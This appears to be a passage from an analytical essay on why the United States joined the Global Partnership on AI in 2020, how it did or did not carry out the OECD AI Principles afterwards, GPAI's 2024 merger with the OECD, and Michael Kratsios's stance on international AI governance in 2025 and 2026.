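They did so on 28 May, at a video meeting on the pandemic that Kratsios and Droegemeier led under the American G7 presidency. The ministers' declaration (G7, 2020) lists the launch among several things that they "intend to work collaboratively" to do. The AP and Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) both reported prematurely that the partnership had launched that day. Kratsios told Fox News that the official launch was still several weeks away.

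Fourteen countries and the EU founded the partnership on 15 June, although the EU's formal accession was still under way. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### The case against China

Kratsios made China the main theme of his article. He wrote that authoritarian regimes were twisting AI to violate rights, and that the Chinese Communist Party was "reportedly" using it to find and punish people who criticised its response to the pandemic. He described the colour codes used to decide who could go out and who had to quarantine as "a type of coronavirus social-credit score". The comparison is loose, because a quarantine control, though intrusive, need not rate anyone's loyalty or general conduct. In the Fox News interview, Kratsios dropped the "reportedly"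 and said China was tracking citizens' speech on social networks and acting against critics.

FedScoop's *The US joined a global AI partnership for coronavirus recovery* reports that he also complained about Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and that the United States intended to "push back". Kratsios compared the partnership to the Prague Proposals, non-binding recommendations on 5G security, and the Blue Dot Network, a scheme for certifying infrastructure projects. Washington had supported both as alternatives to Chinese technology and investment.

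But Kratsios had also insisted that the partnership would not set standards, which makes it an odd response to a contest over standards. Its members could share information and perhaps produce useful research, but they would still have to oppose the Chinese proposals at the UN agency. The argument about surveillance has a similar limit. A group of countries that excludes China can show that other ways of using AI are possible, and it might influence what third countries buy, but it has no obvious means of changing what the Chinese police do.

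Kratsios said China "will not be able to join" the partnership because it was not meeting the standards of the principles. The founding statement does not mention China or bar it from joining. Its members say only that they look forward to working with "other interested countries and partners". China had supported nearly identical principles at the G20 a year earlier, so Kratsios must have been objecting to its conduct rather than to a refusal to endorse them. Requiring members to have formally accepted the OECD text would have been a simpler way to exclude China, but it is doubtful that every founding member could have met that requirement.

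### Had every founder accepted the OECD principles?

Twelve of the fourteen founding countries were OECD members and had accepted the Recommendation in May 2019. The European Commission had backed it. The other two countries, India and Singapore, were not OECD members and were not among the six non-members that signed up at the time.

Either could have become an Adherent during the following year, but the founding statement does not mention it. India had at least supported the G20 version of the principles. According to ETCentric, Bloomberg reported that the partnership would "ask member states to follow" the OECD principles, which a country can agree to do without becoming an Adherent. It is safe to conclude that every founder endorsed values that the OECD had written down, and that at least twelve countries had formally accepted the OECD text.

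Singapore also fits poorly with the description of the partnership as a group of "like-minded democracies", which Kratsios used again in the Fox News interview, because one party has governed the country since before its independence. Its membership is easier to explain if the founders wanted capable partners friendly to the West and did not apply a strict test of democracy.

### Why Washington changed its mind

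Kratsios said the United States joined because negotiations had changed the partnership's scope and because the partnership would act as a check on China. The American presidency of the G7 and the pandemic may also have influenced the decision.

The change in scope is the explanation with the best support in the documents, because readers can compare the draft of May 2019 with the founding statement. But most of the new structure was public by November 2019, and Parker was still objecting in January, so either the later wording about the OECD mattered a great deal to the Americans or something else changed in the spring. Sarah Box, an OECD official, described a more gradual process in which countries "needed to reach a certain comfort level with the concept", according to Rijksoverheid's *G7 science ministers pledge to launch 'Global AI Partnership'*.

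The explanation based on China rests on what officials said, since neither the ministers' declaration nor the founding statement names the country. Kratsios had already warned about authoritarian governments in his Paris speech of May 2019, while the administration was keeping its distance from the panel, so concern about China cannot explain the reversal by itself. That concern may have carried more weight a year later, during a trade war and a dispute over the origins of the pandemic. Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist, found the American decision "a bit surprising on the basis of earlier discussions". He thought China's rapid progress in AI had convinced Washington "that it was better to partner than play on its own". His argument differs from Kratsios's because it concerns China's technical strength rather than its treatment of critics, and he was not speaking for the American government.

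The United States held the G7 presidency and ran the meeting at which ministers agreed to the launch. The documents do not show that this caused its decision to join, although Kratsios did call the presidency "a critical opportunity" to shape AI. The presidency might have mattered because an administration that kept refusing would have had to chair the G7 for a year while its partners built the new body without it. By joining, it could announce the launch at its own meeting and influence the wording.

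The pandemic influenced the partnership's first tasks, since both the declaration and the founding statement include work on COVID-19. Kratsios tweeted that the pandemic had "made clear" why AI should develop in line with privacy, freedom and civil liberties, but by his own account the negotiations had begun well before it. There is little evidence that the pandemic did more than shape those first tasks, give the ministers a reason to meet in May and provide Kratsios with a topical example.

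The United States most likely joined because the partnership's ties to the OECD made it acceptable and the G7 presidency made May 2020 a convenient time. China was probably a real concern, but it was also the easiest reason to give in public. The South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China* reported that Kratsios admitted to Bloomberg that the administration had generally been sceptical of multilateral agreements. The administration's supporters were more likely to accept a new one if it was aimed at Beijing.

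## What became of the commitments, 2020 to 2026

By accepting the OECD Recommendation, the United States had made a political commitment to do its best to carry it out. Its first chance came in 2020, when the White House wrote two sets of AI principles for federal agencies. One covers the regulation of companies and the other covers the government's own use of AI, but neither mentions the OECD.

### The guidance on regulating companies

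The February 2019 executive order had called for a memorandum on regulation within 180 days. Russell Vought, acting director of the Office of Management and Budget, published a draft in January 2020, about five months late, under the title *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. Vought issued the final version on 17 November.

The memorandum's ten principles overlap with the OECD's on safety, transparency, fairness and risk management. They include non-discrimination, which Kratsios had left out of his Paris speech, and the introduction lists human rights among "American values". But agencies were to consider new regulation only after deciding it was necessary, and to avoid a "precautionary approach" that held AI to an impossibly high standard.

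On some points the memorandum asks for less than the Recommendation:

- The OECD wanted people harmed by an AI system to get enough information to challenge the outcome. Vought accepted that disclosure might help people make informed decisions, but told agencies to check first whether existing rules were enough. He did not mention a right to challenge anything.
- Accountability is one of the OECD's five values-based principles. In the memorandum it comes up mainly under costs and benefits, as something whose price agencies should work out.
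- The memorandum has no equivalent of the OECD's fair transition for workers.

Vought made the final version a little friendlier to other governments than the draft, adding that agencies should consider "existing international frameworks to which the United States has committed itself". The Recommendation is the most likely example, though the memorandum never cites it directly. But the United States had already accepted the Recommendation when the draft came out, so public comments, or the decision to join GPAI between the two versions, may better explain the addition.

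Vought also replaced the draft's aim of "consistent" regulatory approaches with "compatible" ones, which leaves countries more room to differ. He added that talks could prevent needless divergence from the rules of major trading partners. This resembles Mathiesen's argument that American companies might have to accept other countries' rules anyway.

Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the final guidance reasoned but saw "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on regulation. That effect was hard to judge because agencies' plans for following the memorandum were not due until 17 May 2021, four months after Trump left office.

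### The order on the government's own use

In December 2020 Trump signed a second executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2020), with nine principles that agencies "shall adhere to" when they build, buy or use AI. Among other things, their systems had to be accurate, secure, understandable and traceable, and agencies had to monitor and audit their safeguards. The order also required each agency to list its AI uses every year, publish the list where possible, and fix or retire any system that violated the principles.

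The order is much firmer than anything in the OECD text, and it is probably the closest the first Trump administration came to implementing the values-based principles. But it has large gaps. It exempts defence and national security systems, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a person harmed by a federal system gained no new way to challenge the result.

It is also unclear whether the Recommendation had much influence on the two documents. The order cites earlier AI principles from the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which cover similar subjects. Apart from Vought's line about international frameworks, nothing in either document would clearly have been different if the United States had abstained in Paris.

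### The agreement with Britain

On 25 September 2020 Kratsios and two British ministers signed the *Declaration of the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2020) on AI research. The two governments "intend" to coordinate research plans, encourage exchanges of researchers and students, and start a dialogue, but the declaration sets no budget or deadlines. It opposes the use of AI for "authoritarianism and repression" but does not mention China, and it refers to "multilateral cooperation frameworks" without naming the OECD or GPAI. The White House announcement, however, described the agreement as building on earlier work with "likeminded international partners", according to insideHPC's *U.S. Announces AI R&D Agreement with UK* (2020).

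Liesje Schreinemacher, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, wondered why the US and UK needed a separate arrangement when both belonged to the global partnership, and "what that means for the GPAI", according to Global Government Forum's *US-UK AI cooperation deal lands in a crowded landscape* (2020). Lawmakers in Brussels also worried that the US was using deals with individual countries to undermine the EU's planned AI rules.

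John Whittingdale, a British minister, replied that the two governments had reached the agreement a couple of years earlier and had needed time to work out the details. If so, the Americans are unlikely to have conceived it to bypass GPAI. Still, Kratsios had wanted GPAI to do more on research and commercialisation, and within four months of the United States joining, he was arranging research cooperation outside it.

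### GPAI's work and its merger with the OECD

Canada hosted GPAI's first summit in December 2020. GPAI had 25 members by November 2021 and 29 a year later. Its experts worked on the four planned subjects and on the pandemic. Japan added a support centre in Tokyo to those in Montreal and Paris.

The partnership then nearly lost its host, because the OECD's agreement to house the secretariat was due to end in December 2023 and the members failed to negotiate a new one. They extended the old agreement by six months and asked a working group, initially of 18 members, to find a permanent solution, according to a concept note by GPAI (2024). The group proposed either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or merging GPAI with the OECD's own AI programme under the GPAI name. The members chose the merger, partly to reduce "costs and duplication", and the OECD (2024) announced it at a meeting in New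 Delhi in July.

Chivot complained about duplication in 2018, before the partnership existed, and American officials reportedly worried about a conflict with the OECD. The merger suggests that these concerns had merit. It also reversed part of what the Americans won in 2020, when Kratsios insisted that GPAI would not make policy. Under the 2024 note, GPAI's governments discuss "AI governance and policy" and approve guidance documents and frameworks. At GPAI's summit in Belgrade that December, an OECD speaker listed "developing policy standards and guidance" among its purposes.

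The United States was on the steering committees of both GPAI and the OECD's AI working party at the time, and GPAI's governing bodies approved the plan. But the Biden administration was then in office and may not have shared Kratsios's objection.

The experts lost some of the independence that Canada and France had first planned for them. They can propose and carry out projects, but their work carries the GPAI name only if the governments approve it.

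According to the note, by June 2024 all members of the OECD and GPAI had accepted either the Recommendation or the same principles, copied word for word into GPAI's rules. A country such as India could therefore be a full member of GPAI without being an Adherent to the Recommendation.

The OECD updated the Recommendation the same year, adding more on safety, privacy, intellectual property and false information after the arrival of generative AI. More countries have since joined the 42 that accepted the original in 2019, but the number of GPAI members does not show how many Adherents there are.

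The partnership now has 46 countries and the EU as members, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Most of the growth since 2022 came from the merger, which brought in every OECD member, so that growth is weak evidence of GPAI's appeal. The two newest members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, joined in February 2026. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, which makes Kratsios's old description of the partnership as a group of like-minded democracies even harder to defend.

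It is difficult to say what GPAI has achieved. In Belgrade the OECD promised a toolkit for putting the principles into practice, an index of countries' AI resources, a common way to report AI incidents and a standard for measuring AI's environmental impact. A statement from the ministers' meeting of February 2026 (GPAI 2026) again lists a policy toolkit among the key projects, along with data on computing capacity, analysis of AI agents and work on AI in agriculture. The ministers praised GPAI, their own organisation, for building "important bridges" between research and policy, but they gave no example of a government that had changed a policy because of it.

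### Is the United States still a member?

On paper, the United States still belongs to GPAI and adheres to the OECD AI Principles. In January 2026 Trump issued a memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), on leaving bodies he considered contrary to American interests. After Malta and Saudi Arabia joined GPAI the following month, the OECD still described the partnership as including all OECD members, which include the United States. There is also no sign that Washington has withdrawn its acceptance of the OECD Recommendation that contains the Principles.

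It is reasonable to call the United States a member of GPAI, but there is too little evidence to say that it is doing much there. The steering committee seats date from 2024. The ministers' statement of February 2026 does not list who attended, although Kratsios was in New Delhi for the summit where the ministers met.

### Kratsios's second round of diplomacy

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made Kratsios director of OSTP. In February the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, although it was not binding. American officials did not reject global governance as such at that point, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

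Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI in September, at a UN Security Council debate held the day before the UN launched a yearly dialogue on AI. CSIS reported that the United States was alone in pushing back.

He sounded milder in Montreal in December, when he opened a meeting of G7 technology ministers. He warned them against "undue regulatory burdens" but said that the benefits of AI "will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation". He added that governments needed "regulatory and non-regulatory policy frameworks" to earn the public's trust. He told Fox News that he wanted "smart, sector-specific regulations tailored to each nation's priorities".

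In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios again backed sector-specific rules and called public trust a condition for the spread of AI (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He also said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and argued that AI governance "must be local". He said countries should avoid international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Instead, he offered American technology, with financing to help poorer countries buy it and volunteers to help them use it.

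Kratsios criticised only one forum by name, the UN dialogue, for its "general atmosphere of fear". He mentioned neither the OECD nor GPAI. But he described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", and the first principle of the Recommendation asks those who build and run AI to reduce inequalities and protect the environment. The United States still accepts that text, and it is difficult to see how he would defend it.

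In May 2026, G7 ministers updated the reporting system for the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 code for AI developers. The G7 leaders met at Evian, in France, the next month. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leaders' texts left the process out. The leaders did agree on measures to protect children online, and favoured a "harmonized, interoperable framework" over separate national rules. Since the G7 works by consensus, Trump evidently accepted more than purely local governance on that subject.

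Trump also attended a lunch at Evian where the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. No binding commitments followed.

Later that month, at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, the United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. In July Washington sent an OSTP adviser to the first session of the UN dialogue that Kratsios had criticised.

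### The two terms compared

| Subject | 2019 and 2020 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Kratsios warned against "onerous and duplicative" rules; Vought allowed for narrow, evidence-based ones | Kratsios warned against "undue" burdens but also against complete deregulation, and backed rules for particular sectors |
| Like-minded partners | Democracies that share principles and sit in the same body | Countries that adopt American technology or sign American-led statements |
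| China | A reason to join GPAI | A rival for influence in international bodies, according to the AI Action Plan of July 2025; not named by Kratsios in New Delhi |
| International bodies | Acceptable if they set no standards and made no policy | No "global governance", and no "purely symbolic" efforts either |

The US position on regulation has hardly changed. In his memorandum, Vought repeatedly used the phrase "regulatory and non-regulatory" and argued that the spread of AI would depend on public trust. Kratsios used the same phrase and made the same argument in Montreal five years later. He is prepared to defend more domestic regulation than his rejection of global governance might suggest.

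Kratsios's view of international bodies has arguably not changed either. In 2020 he accepted GPAI only after insisting that it would not make policy, and he admitted that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements. The UN dialogue includes China and every other member state, and its supporters hope it will lead towards common rules. An official who disliked the first design of GPAI would probably dislike the UN dialogue more. On this reading, Kratsios raised the same objection to a more ambitious proposal, and the Pax Silica statement shows that he will still work with partners on American terms.

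CSIS took the other view. It contrasted his UN speech with the American endorsements of 2019 and 2020, and read the speech as a sign of scepticism even towards voluntary agreements. The American refusal to sign the Paris declaration is the best evidence for this. The declaration was no more binding than the OECD Recommendation, which Kratsios had presented as a historic first. China signed the declaration, but the United States had endorsed the G20 principles in 2019 even though China supported them too.

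The New Delhi speech suggests the same. If binding texts sacrifice self-determination and non-binding ones are merely symbolic, an organisation like the OECD has little left to write. In 2019, by contrast, Kratsios thought that a non-binding statement of shared values sent "a strong message".

The approach to China has also changed. In 2020 Kratsios wanted to respond to Beijing by joining a body that China could not enter. According to the CSIS analysis, the administration's July 2025 strategy, the AI Action Plan, still aims to counter Chinese influence in international organisations, but Kratsios tried to reduce the role of those organisations rather than lead them. He now relies on exports to counter China's influence.

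The second reading therefore fits international texts better, and the first fits regulation better. The United States has hardened its position less than "totally reject" suggests, since it has kept its seat in GPAI, signed the Evian declarations and sent someone to Geneva. But Kratsios probably would not recommend signing the OECD principles if they were new in 2026.
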